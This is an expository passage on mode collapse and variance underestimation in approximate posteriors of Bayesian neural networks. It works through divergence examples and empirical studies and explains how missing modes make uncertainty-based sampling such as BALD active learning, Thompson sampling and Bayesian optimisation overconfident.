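# Mode collapse and overconfidence in neural network predictive distributions, and their effect on uncertainty-based sampling

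## Predictive distributions, approximate posteriors and choosing data by uncertainty

A neural network's *predictive distribution* is the probability distribution it outputs for an input. In classification, it gives a probability for each possible label. When the task is to predict a number, the network usually outputs a mean and a variance. The distribution should be wide where the network has little relevant training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that interval, the model's predictions are wrong, but its predicted standard deviation grows, so a user can see that the predictions are unreliable. Many networks instead stay confident in regions where they have seen no data.

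One proposed explanation for overconfidence is *mode collapse*, in the Bayesian sense. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data but make different predictions elsewhere, and methods meant to average over all these settings often cover only one. Overconfidence is most concerning when a program uses uncertainty to decide which data to collect next. The program skips inputs on which the network is confident but wrong, because labeling them seems unlikely to help, so those mistakes aren't corrected.

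### From weights to predictions

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights $w$. The Bayesian treatment, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed for neural networks in the 1990s, keeps a probability distribution over all settings. It starts from a *prior* $p(w)$, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight, and updates it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

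Here $p(D\mid w)$ measures how well the network with weights $w$ fits the data. The left-hand side is the *posterior*. To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior density:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

In practice, software computes the sum on the right by drawing $M$ weight settings, running $x$ through each of the resulting networks, and averaging the outputs.

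The exact posterior over the weights depends on $p(D)$, an integral over every possible weight setting, which nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. Practitioners therefore use an *approximate posterior* $q(w)$, a simpler distribution they can sample from.

A *mode* of the posterior is a region of high density. Some modes are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. An approximation can ignore these duplicates without losing anything. Two modes are *functionally distinct* if their networks predict differently, and only these modes matter for what follows. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider an approximation good if it reproduces the task-relevant features of the exact posterior's predictions, even if its distribution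 over weights differs from the exact one.

### Six ways to get a predictive distribution

*Mean-field variational inference* gives every weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts all the means and variances until their product lies as close as possible to the posterior. "Close" means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)-\log p(w\mid D)]$. The unknown $p(D)$ enters this only as a constant, so the optimiser can maximise a computable quantity instead, the *evidence lower bound*:

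$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises distance from the prior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm that optimises this objective with ordinary gradient updates. Predictions are averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The method stores two numbers per weight, where a standard network stores one.

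*MC dropout* takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time and passing the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread (plus a noise term) is the uncertainty. They derived the procedure as a form of variational inference in which $q$ either keeps a unit's outgoing weights or sets them to zero. This makes $q$ highly multimodal in weight space but mostly doesn't protect against missing modes of the posterior, because every pass uses a thinned copy of one trained network, and the modes created by switching units on and off need not coincide with the posterior's. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep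 learning*, describe MC dropout as concentrating around a single mode.

The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian to the posterior over a trained network's weights. It treats the trained weights as a peak of the posterior, measures the curvature of the log posterior there, and chooses a Gaussian whose log density has the same curvature. Directions in which changing the weights hardly affects the fit therefore get a large variance. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no retraining, and *laplax* (2025), a software package for it, presents it as a way to make standard networks Bayesian after training. However, the Gaussian has only one peak, located at the weights where training stopped.

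A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained independently from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended using five networks by default. They trained every network on the full training set, because giving each one its own random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse. Random starting weights and data order supplied enough variety. They offered the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, point out that it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, because nothing ensures that the networks land in each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. Networks with separate starts can still reach separate modes, which a single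 Gaussian cannot do.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion using gradients of the log posterior, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Repeating this many times yields posterior samples of the weights, and the final prediction is the average of the predictions made with each sample.

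The *infinite-width Gaussian process* does not use weights. Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process as the layer's width goes to infinity. *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) uses this result to motivate neural networks in optimisation. In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. For regression with Gaussian noise, conditioning that distribution on the data gives the exact predictive mean and variance through matrix algebra.

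HMC and the Gaussian process serve as references for what exact inference would give. HMC converges on the true posterior given enough samples and a well-tuned simulation, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). The Gaussian process is exact for an infinitely wide network and close for moderately wide ones. The two methods have different sources of error, so agreement between them is evidence that both are accurate. Foong and colleagues found the two methods' predictions almost indistinguishable on a small regression problem with 50 hidden units. The comparison requires a sensible prior, in which each weight's variance shrinks as the layer feeding into it widens. If every weight has a prior variance of 1 whatever the layer's width, the output at the origin of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, which is far too large for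 normalised data.

Both references work less well on larger problems. The computing time for exact Gaussian process regression grows roughly with the cube of the number of data points. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a modern image classifier using 512 of Google's TPU chips, and report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Even so, their separate runs did not fully agree. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 image test set passed a standard convergence check, while some individual weights failed it badly. HMC is therefore the best reference available at that scale, but not an exact one. Sommer and Rügamer argue that newer samplers, which start each run from an already optimised network, now need about as much computation as the optimisation itself.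 Their paper is a work of advocacy, but they still list sufficient exploration of the posterior among the core unsolved problems.

### What "collapse" means

The term "mode collapse" has at least three uses in this literature, and searching for it mostly turns up a sense not relevant here. In work on generative models, it means that a system produces only a few kinds of output, as when an image generator keeps drawing near-identical faces. The modes in this sense are clusters in the data, not modes of a distribution over weights.

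Mode collapse here means that an approximate posterior $q$ covers only one or a few of the posterior's modes. Gillis and Trappenberg use the term in this sense to discuss why variational networks underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization*, trace the effect to how variational methods minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They connect the same minimisation to *variance underestimation*, where $q$ is too narrow around the mode it covers. Widening a Gaussian around one solution may correct the variance but leave the other modes uncovered.

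Their own paper is about *posterior collapse*, in which the approximate posterior falls back to the prior and the model explains the data as noise. The symptom is nearly the reverse of mode collapse, because the weights stay as spread out as they were before training, so the model has learned almost nothing from the data. Both failures occur in Bayesian neural networks trained by variational inference, so a paper that reports "collapse" in such a network could mean either.

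### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score them

One coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses. A second, trick coin always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. The right prediction for the next toss of either coin is 50% heads. The uncertainty about the first coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from noise and more data will not reduce it. The uncertainty about the trick coin is *epistemic*, and one toss removes it.

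In a neural network, epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement among the networks that are plausible under the posterior. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less objective than the coin example suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the input features. For example, adding a sensor may make it possible to predict variation that previously looked like noise.

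*Predictive entropy* measures the total. For averaged class probabilities $\bar p_c$ it equals $H=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log_2\bar p_c$, in bits. Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, and a certain prediction gives 0. Noise and ignorance both raise it. For regression, the usual total is the *predictive variance*, which splits neatly when each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$:

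$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If two networks predict 2 and 8, each with a noise variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 9 = 10. With only one of the networks, the total would be 1.

*BALD*, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, isolates the epistemic part for classification. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, began from a natural goal: ask for the label that should most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the weights. Computed directly, this is hopeless for a large network, because it needs the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights, and a fresh posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. They noticed that the expected reduction equals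 the mutual information between the label and the weights, and mutual information is symmetric. One can therefore compute it from the outputs alone, using the current posterior:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p(y\mid x,w_m)\Big]-\frac1M\sum_m H\big[p(y\mid x,w_m)\big]$$

This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when each network is confident but their predictions differ.

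Suppose two networks predict a yes-or-no label, and both give "yes" a probability of 0.5. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so BALD is 0. If one network instead outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only $-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx 0.08$ bits. BALD is then about 0.92 bits, close to the maximum.

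When an approximate posterior misses the mode containing the second network, only the output of 0.99 remains. The averaged and individual predictions are then the same, so BALD falls from 0.92 to 0. Predictive entropy also falls, from 1 bit to 0.08, so switching to this cruder score doesn't help.

| Probability of "yes" from each network | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average individual entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
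|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 alone | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.001 |

The last row is closer to a real single-mode approximation. Its samples vary a little around one solution, so BALD is slightly above zero but nearly a thousand times smaller than with the missing mode included.

BALD has faults even when the sampled networks cover every mode. Gillis and Trappenberg report a criticism that it can understate epistemic uncertainty when networks disagree but none is individually confident. For example, two networks that output 0.3 and 0.7 score only 0.12 bits. Other researchers have proposed comparing the networks pair by pair instead, which may measure disagreement better. But any such score is computed only from the sampled networks, so it can't reflect disagreement with a network that wasn't sampled.

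*Overconfidence* also needs a reference. A network may be overconfident relative to its actual error rate, or relative to the exact posterior for the same model and prior, and it can be one without the other. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee when the model is wrong for the new data. Missing modes can explain a gap between the approximation and the exact posterior, but not errors that the exact posterior would also make.

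### Three loops that run on uncertainty

*Pool-based active learning* starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. Each round trains the model, scores every example in the pool with an *acquisition function* such as predictive entropy or BALD, sends the top scorers to a human for labelling, and adds them to the training set. In the handwritten-digit experiments in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (Pop and Fulop, 2018), the loop began with 20 labelled images and added 10 at a time until it had 1,000, out of a pool of nearly 60,000. Houlsby and colleagues observe that plain entropy can repeatedly select inputs whose labels are noisy, where the networks all make similarly uncertain predictions. BALD avoids those inputs, but when a mode is missing, it also passes over inputs on which that mode's predictions would have differed from the rest.

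*Thompson sampling* is a rule for choosing actions. Its standard setting is the contextual bandit, where in each round the program sees a situation (say, a visitor to a news site), picks one of several actions (which story to show), and sees the reward for that action only. The program draws one set of weights from the posterior, takes the action that looks best under those weights, and updates the posterior with the reward. It therefore tries each action with the posterior probability that this action is best. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* tested Bayes by Backprop on this kind of problem, and Gal and Ghahramani suggested using dropout samples for the same purpose in reinforcement learning. Researchers measure the outcome by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If regret grows linearly, the average loss per round never falls to zero. All the exploration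 comes from the spread of the samples, so the program won't try a promising action that looks best only in a mode that $q$ leaves out.

*Bayesian optimisation* searches for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies it to carbon capture and storage operations. The program fits a *surrogate*, a model that is quick to evaluate, to the evaluations so far. It then uses an acquisition function to pick the next point, balancing a high predicted value against high uncertainty. One common acquisition function adds a multiple of the predictive standard deviation to the predicted mean. The program evaluates the original function at that point, refits the surrogate and repeats. Gaussian processes are the traditional surrogate. Neural networks can be used instead, but they need one of the approximations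 above.

Scientists use a similar loop to fit the parameters of a slow computer simulation. Standard sampling methods would need between a hundred thousand and ten million runs, so they train a surrogate model on a few runs and use its uncertainty to choose the next ones. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* that the parameter values consistent with the data often occupy a tiny, unknown part of the parameter space, which the first runs can miss entirely. If they do, the surrogate has to be uncertain about that part, or the later runs will miss it too.

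## How an approximate posterior comes to miss modes

Variational inference picks the $q$ that maximises the evidence lower bound. This favours approximations that leave modes out, as one can see by writing out the divergence between $q$ and the posterior and replacing the posterior using Bayes' rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w)-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)\big]+\log p(D)$$

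Rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any increase in the bound is an equal decrease in the divergence from the posterior.

From here on, $p$ without arguments stands for the posterior. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\int q\log(q/p)$ is an average over $q$, so regions where $q$ has no mass contribute nothing, even if $p$ has mass there. Regions where $q$ has mass and $p$ has almost none contribute a lot, because $\log(q/p)$ is large there. Omitting a mode increases the divergence only because $q$ must still integrate to 1. If $q$ omits half of the posterior's mass, its density on the other half is twice that of $p$, which adds $\log 2$ to the average.

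Software makes this worse by estimating the bound's expectations from weights drawn from $q$. If $q has no mass at a mode, none of the samples come from that mode, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, averages over $p$ and becomes infinite if $q$ is zero anywhere that $p$ is not. But estimating it requires samples from the posterior, as Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) point out in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, and people use variational inference because they lack such samples.

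### A worked example

Let $p$ be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and let $q$ be a single Gaussian. The table gives the loss for three choices of $q$. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Candidate $q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, variance 1 (one component) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
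| Mean 0, variance 7.5 (best centred Gaussian under $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Mean 0, variance 10 (same mean and variance as $p$) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Variational inference minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, so it selects the single component, whose divergence is almost exactly $\log 2$. The centred Gaussians have a higher divergence because their density is highest at 0, where $p$ is very low. Under $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ the ranking reverses, and the single component is by far the worst candidate.

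A Gaussian on one component has a lower loss than one at the midpoint only when the components are more than about 5.6 standard deviations apart, slightly less than the separation of 6 in the table. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted a Gaussian to mixtures like this one, starting the optimiser on one of the two components. The Gaussian drifted to the midpoint when the components were less than about 5 standard deviations apart, and stayed on one component at larger separations. Just below 5.6, an optimiser can stay on its first component even though the midpoint would give a lower loss.

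More generally, if the modes are well separated and $q$ reproduces a part of the posterior that holds a fraction $w$ of the mass and omits the rest, then $q=p/w$ on that part and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log w$. This divergence is 2.3 nats when $q$ covers one of ten equal modes and 4.6 nats when it covers one of a hundred. Both are small compared with possible gains in the fit to the data. With 10,000 training examples, a change in $q$ that raises the average log-likelihood by 0.0005 nats per example gains 5 nats.

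The penalty $-\log w$ is the same whether the missing mode agrees with the covered one everywhere or contradicts it on every new input, because the bound depends on the networks' predictions only at the training inputs.

### Between the two directions

The two divergences are points on a continuous scale, the *α-divergence*:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1-\int p(w)^{\alpha}\,q(w)^{1-\alpha}\,dw}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

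The α-divergence becomes $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ as α approaches 0 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ as α approaches 1. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow component and a short, wide one while varying α. At large negative values, the best fit covered only the wide component, which had more mass despite its lower peak. At large positive values it covered both, and most of the change happened around α = 0.5. For α between 0 and 1, the fit tends to cover several modes but misses those far from the main mass.

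Minka also worked out an exact example. A variable $x$ is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and a second variable $y$ always equals $x$. The joint distribution has two modes, (0,0) and (1,1). A mean-field approximation must treat $x$ and $y$ as independent. For every α up to 0.5, the best such approximation puts all its mass on (1,1), so it gives zero probability to (0,0), which has a true probability of 1/4. At α = 1, the approximation matches the individual distributions of $x$ and $y$, but gives probability 3/16 to each of the impossible outcomes (0,1) and (1,0).

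The same dilemma arises with network weights. A single Gaussian that covers two solutions also covers many weight settings between them, and most of those may fit the data badly. Minka concludes that no value of α is best in general, because the best choice depends on which properties of $p$ matter for the task.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019), which studies how such errors affect regret, places variational inference at α = 0 on this scale, expectation propagation at α = 1 and χ² variational inference at α = 2.

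### Collapse when $q$ could represent every mode

A single Gaussian cannot match a two-mode posterior, and Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues associate mode collapse with approximate posteriors that are not expressive enough. However, a sufficiently expressive $q$ can also miss modes. Soletskyi and colleagues gave $q$ the same form as its target, a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, so the divergence could reach zero. Gradient descent still often ended with one mode missing.

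They identified two ways this happens. In *mean alignment*, both components of $q$ move to the same component of the target. This can happen even when the mixture weights are fixed at their correct values. The components of $q$ repel each other, but the repulsion is exponentially small until they overlap, and by then both may have settled near the same mode.

*Vanishing weight* can occur when the mixture weights are free to change. One component of $q$ settles on a target component, and the other component's weight shrinks towards zero. The gradient on a component's mean is proportional to its weight, so the shrinking component almost stops moving. Soletskyi and colleagues estimate that this stall lasts a time of order $e^{R^2}$, where $R$ is the distance of each target mean from the origin. In their ten-dimensional runs, $q$ recovered quickly at $R=1$ and after a long stall at $R=1.9$, but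 the collapse was permanent at $R=2.5$.

Much more flexible approximations behaved similarly. A *normalising flow* uses a neural network to transform a simple distribution into a complicated one, and can represent both modes of this target. In two dimensions, the flow found both modes in a run with $R=2.5$ but lost one in a run with $R=3.1$. Collapse began at smaller separations as the number of dimensions grew, which suggests that networks with millions of weights may be especially prone to it.

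The outcome also depends on the starting point, so restarting from another random seed can help in moderate dimensions. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) analyses another remedy for targets of this kind, fitting $p^\beta$ and changing β during training. A β below 1 flattens the target. For a well-separated Gaussian mixture with β = 1/4, each component becomes twice as wide while the means stay fixed, so modes that were 6 standard deviations apart are now 3 apart. These results all concern targets with two modes in known places, and they establish mechanisms but not how often collapse occurs in real networks.

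### Other routes to a single mode

Some methods that don't minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ over a chosen family also miss modes. In the worked example, a Laplace approximation built at 3 is almost exactly the Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1. It would be the same if the mode at −3 held 99% of the mass, because the method never compares the two modes. Drawing more MC dropout samples gives a better estimate of one trained network's spread but doesn't reach a solution that training didn't find.

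Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has no such limitation in principle, but how long it takes to visit every mode depends on the barriers between them. In the worked example, the log density at 0 is 3.8 nats lower than at the peaks. The simulated particle can cross to the other mode only if its total energy exceeds that barrier, which happens after about 2% of random pushes. If the means are −6 and 6 instead, the barrier is 17.3 nats, and only about three in a hundred million pushes are enough. A run of ordinary length would then stay in its starting mode, and its samples would look stable.

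Stochastic-gradient samplers face the same barriers. They estimate the gradient from a small batch of data and add noise, so each step takes much less computation, but the noise still has to move the weights across a barrier. Wimmer (2025) warns in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that unfavourable posteriors can trap samplers for impractically long times, and recommends running several chains from different starting points.

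However, the one-dimensional picture may exaggerate the problem. Wimmer also reviews evidence that curved paths of nearly constant loss often connect separately trained networks, so some apparent barriers can be bypassed. Modes also seem to be better connected and less pronounced in large networks than in small ones. Even where a path exists, a sampler may not find it in reasonable time.

*Interacting-particle methods* train a group of networks together and add a force that pushes them apart. The networks can still cluster in one mode if the force is too weak at the distances between them. The mean alignment that Soletskyi and colleagues describe is a small example, with the two components of $q$ acting as the particles. Even a strong force can fail if it acts on the weights, because it can separate the networks into different arrangements of the weights that compute the same function.

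### Modes that don't matter

Swapping hidden units creates a very large number of duplicate modes. A layer of $H$ hidden units has $H!$ orderings, and these numbers multiply across layers, so a network with three layers of five units each has more than 1.7 million. The usual Gaussian prior gives all the copies the same density, and they fit the data equally well. The posterior therefore repeats every mode once for each distinct copy, as Gelberg and colleagues show.

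Besides permutations, other changes to the weights also leave the function unchanged. With tanh units, one can flip the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs as they are, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Wimmer notes that this continuous rescaling produces connected ridges rather than separate modes, and that a Gaussian prior favours some points on a ridge over others.

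Suppose $q$ covers one of the $50!$ copies of a solution in a network with 50 hidden units. If the copies are well separated, omitting the rest adds $\log 50!\approx148$ nats to the divergence, yet $q$ makes the same predictions as an approximation that covers them all. Omitting one of two functionally distinct modes adds only 0.69 nats but can remove half of the plausible predictions. The size of the divergence is therefore a poor measure of how much predictive uncertainty is missing.

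The copies can still make the approximation worse if $q$ spreads over several of them. For example, swapping the two hidden units of $f(x)=v_1\tanh(u_1x)+v_2\tanh(u_2x)$ with $(u_1,u_2)=(1,3)$ and $(v_1,v_2)=(2,-2)$ gives a copy with $(u_1,u_2)=(3,1)$ and $(v_1,v_2)=(-2,2)$. Halfway between the two, both outgoing weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Gelberg and colleagues prove that equivalent modes can lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer, where a single Gaussian may end up centered between them. It then fits the data poorly, and its variance may be too large rather than too small.

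*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) reports a related failure in an overparameterized linear regression model. As the number of dimensions increases, the mean-field solution reverts to the prior. Symmetries can thus push an approximation towards underconfidence, whereas missing modes would be expected to make it overconfident.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025) show in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* that functionally distinct modes don't have to come from symmetries. They restricted the inner weights of a two-layer network to finitely many settings and kept a Gaussian prior on the final layer. The exact predictive distribution is then a mixture of Gaussians with one component for each setting.

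Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 parameter settings designed to fit the training data identically without relying on permutations or rescaling. One of their methods relies on ReLU discarding negative values. A hidden unit that receives −0.1 on a training example and one that receives −5 both output 0, but they can behave differently on a new input. At test inputs, different settings produced distinct peaks in the predictive distribution. They conclude that single-mode approximations are overconfident relative to the exact posterior of this model. They acknowledge that with a continuous prior, further solutions might fill the gaps between the peaks. Even then, an approximation based on one setting would be too narrow.

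### Variance that is too small within one mode

An approximation can also be overconfident when the posterior has only one mode. For example, a linear model with two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, can have a Gaussian posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Such a posterior arises when every training input is a multiple of (1, −1), so that the data determine $w_1-w_2$ quite well but give no information about $w_1+w_2$.

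Mean-field variational inference must choose a Gaussian without correlation. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix Σ, the variances $s_i$ that minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ are

$$s_i=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}=1-0.9^2=0.19$$

The mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, which is its variance when the other weight is held fixed, not its overall variance of 1. At the new input (1, 1), the exact variance of the prediction is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, but the mean-field variance is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, a tenth of the exact value. At the familiar input (1, −1), the exact variance is 0.2 and the mean-field variance is also 0.38, which is too large. The approximation gives the same uncertainty for both inputs, although the data provide no information about the first.

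No mode is missing here, and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would match the posterior exactly. A deep ensemble can also be too narrow within each mode it reaches, because it represents each trained solution with a single point.

Minka gives a more extreme example of a narrow fit, in which $p$ is a plateau formed by 100 identical Gaussians in a row and the best $q$ is only as wide as one of them. This is roughly right for clearly negative α. With unit-variance components and α = −1, for instance, the divergence becomes infinite once the variance of $q$ exceeds 2. The example does not hold for ordinary variational inference (α = 0), where the best Gaussian spreads along the plateau until its tails reach the ends. The narrowness in the two-weight example requires both the independence assumption and the direction of the divergence.

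Maroñas, Paredes and Ramos (2019), in *Calibration of Deep Probabilistic Models with Decoupled Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe mode collapse as another name for variance underestimation, but one of their own experiments shows that an approximation can perform poorly even when there are no other modes to miss. They trained a four-class classifier with no hidden layers, whose posterior has a single mode. With a prior variance of 16, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an accuracy of 85% and a calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 0.05. The mean-field approximation had an accuracy of 61% and a calibration error of 0.25.

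Poor optimisation probably contributed to that gap, since missing modes can't explain it and a variance that is too small doesn't fully explain it. A very narrow $q$ around a good solution should perform much like a single trained network, and the single network they trained was 83% accurate. A bad result from a mean-field network is therefore, on its own, weak evidence for either failure.

Independence between weights does not always make predictions too narrow, either. The output of a deep network depends on products of weights from different layers. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent, $ab$ and $ac$ can still be correlated, because both contain $a$. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that depth can make up for the simplicity of the weight distribution in this way. Under mild assumptions, a mean-field network with three sufficiently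 wide layers can represent any predictive distribution, including one with several modes. This result concerns only which distributions the family contains, and experiments by Soletskyi and colleagues show that an optimiser can miss a good approximation even when the family contains a perfect one.

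## How much the missed modes change the predictions

*Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that functionally distinct modes exist even in very simple networks, although most modes are duplicates. Nobody can list the modes of a large network, so researchers compare networks drawn from around one trained solution with networks trained from separate random starts.

### Sampling around one solution

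Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) directly measured how much the missed modes change the predictions in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The networks reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Some experiments also used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes.

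They drew more networks from around each trained one in four ways: stepping away from the trained weights in random directions, applying dropout, fitting an independent Gaussian to each weight's values late in training (a diagonal Gaussian), and fitting a Gaussian along the few directions in which the weights had varied most (a low-rank Gaussian).

Their measure of disagreement is the share of test images that two networks label differently, divided by the sampled network's error rate. They divide by the error rate because less accurate networks disagree more often simply by making more mistakes. Two networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors, for example, would disagree on about 19% of CIFAR-10 images. Independently trained networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors were unrelated, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four local methods.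 Local samples could disagree more only by becoming less accurate, even when their weights had moved far. The advantage of independent training was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks.

They then tested the CIFAR-10 models on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that belong to none of the models' ten classes. For each method, they took five networks and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average.

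| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN | Relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 | 40% |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Rank-5 Gaussian | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

This divergence, averaged over the networks, equals BALD. (Fort and colleagues' printed formula sums the five terms without dividing by five, which doesn't affect the ratios.) An active-learning program using the diagonal Gaussian would therefore measure about one eleventh of the disagreement found across independent runs.

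Averaging reduces confidence only where the networks disagree. Suppose five networks each give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a house number. Their average is also 0.95, as it would be with 500 such networks. If two of the five instead give "dog" 0.95 and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the average probability of "cat" falls to 0.57, even though each network is as overconfident as before.

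The Gaussians came from the path of ordinary training, not from maximising the evidence lower bound, so they describe the neighbourhood of a solution better than they describe any particular variational method. The experiment also had no exact posterior for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 0.384 is the right amount of disagreement.

Fort and colleagues also followed the curved low-loss paths that connect independently trained networks, and found that predictions changed along them while accuracy hardly did. It may therefore be possible to find a varied ensemble without leaving one connected region.

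### Ensembles confined to one basin

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility. A *basin* is a roughly convex region of low loss, so averaging the weights of networks in the same basin should give another good network. Averaging the weights of five independently trained networks usually gives a bad one. On CIFAR-10, random weighted averages were about 72 percentage points less accurate than the networks themselves.

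To build an ensemble in one basin, the researchers trained one network partway, made five copies, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. On CIFAR-100, they made the copies after 40 of 190 epochs (passes through the training data). The copies stayed in one basin, and averaging their weights barely reduced accuracy. The table gives test accuracies for ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

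| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (average) | 93.01% | 73.44% | 55.36% |
| Five networks in one basin | 94.17% | 75.92% | 59.83% |
| Five in one basin, with distillation | 94.46% | 77.56% | 62.61% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 94.43% | 78.15% | 62.85% |

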